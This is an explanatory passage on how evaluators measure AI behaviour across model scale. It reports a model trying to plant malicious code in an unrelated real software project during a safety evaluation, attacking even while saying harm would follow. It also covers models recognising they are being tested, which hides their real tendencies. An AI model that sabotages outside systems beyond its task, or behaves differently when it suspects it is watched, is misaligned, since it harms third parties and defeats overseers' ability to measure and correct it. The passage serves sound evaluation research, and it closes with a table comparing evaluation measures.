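It is harder to control whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often various models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the later Mythos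 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

Two explanations unrelated to scale could account for what looks like a sudden improvement on a chart. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. Anthropic also found that a related problem, biased reasoning, had decreased across its models over time, and suggests that changes to its training environments were responsible.

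Comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested would help only partly. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it named alignment testing as the purpose 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model can evidently have grounds for suspicion that don't appear in its reasoning.

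Evaluators can't correct for this with a simple formula based on model size either. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular trend across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, after excluding the Qwen family for its anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no uniform trend. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the strongest internal signal either fluctuated or weakened as models grew. Evaluators therefore have to measure test recognition separately for each model.

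Practical obstacles can also hide a tendency. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was an obstacle that had blocked them or probably would. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room in its context, the text it can work with at once. A more capable successor with the same inclinations, or the same model with better tools, might attack far more often.

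The curve needs to be based on observed behaviour rather than on the model's answers to questions about it. In a reconstruction of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added more and more evidence that the target was a real person. When questioned, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would cause harm, but it still attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. A curve based on its answers would have shown a large change, although its behaviour stayed the same.

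### What each measure reveals, hides and can invent

No single measure is enough for all nine steps. The most useful pairs combine measures with different weaknesses, such as an all-or-nothing score with component curves, or a probe with an intervention.

| Measure | Reveals | Hides | Can invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | Overall progress in predicting text | Separate skills that arrive suddenly | A jump in another score, if used as the axis, because it compresses scale |
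| All-or-nothing score | Whether the whole task gets done | Progress too small for the number of trials | A late climb from steady improvement |
| Partial-credit score | Progress on parts of a task | Components that jump at different sizes | Progress from better length or format alone |
| Curves for separate items or components, including POLCA's loss curves | Which part changed, and how abruptly | Failure to combine the parts | Steep curves by chance, when there are many to choose from |
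| Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) | How much of its ability a system uses for a stated goal | Growth in ability, unstated goals and half-hearted effort throughout | Jumps where full effort barely beats random play |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) | How well a goal predicts behaviour | A switch from pursuit to avoidance, unless the score has a sign | Acceleration near perfect play, and growth from longer tasks |
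| Utility fit and preference cycles | Consistency of stated preferences | Whether the model would act on them | Thresholds from majority voting or a habit of choosing one letter |
| Error-incoherence | Whether failures are consistent | The total amount of error | Apparent loss of coherence as accuracy improves |
| Time horizon | The length of task an agent can manage | Jumps on a few tasks, and whether ability or persistence changed | Shifts caused by new tasks or different rules on cheating |
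| Probe | Information present in the activations | Whether the model uses it | A jump when the information only becomes easier to read |
| Intervention | Whether a mechanism affects the output | Backup copies, and influence too weak to change the answer | Effects of activations the model would never produce itself |
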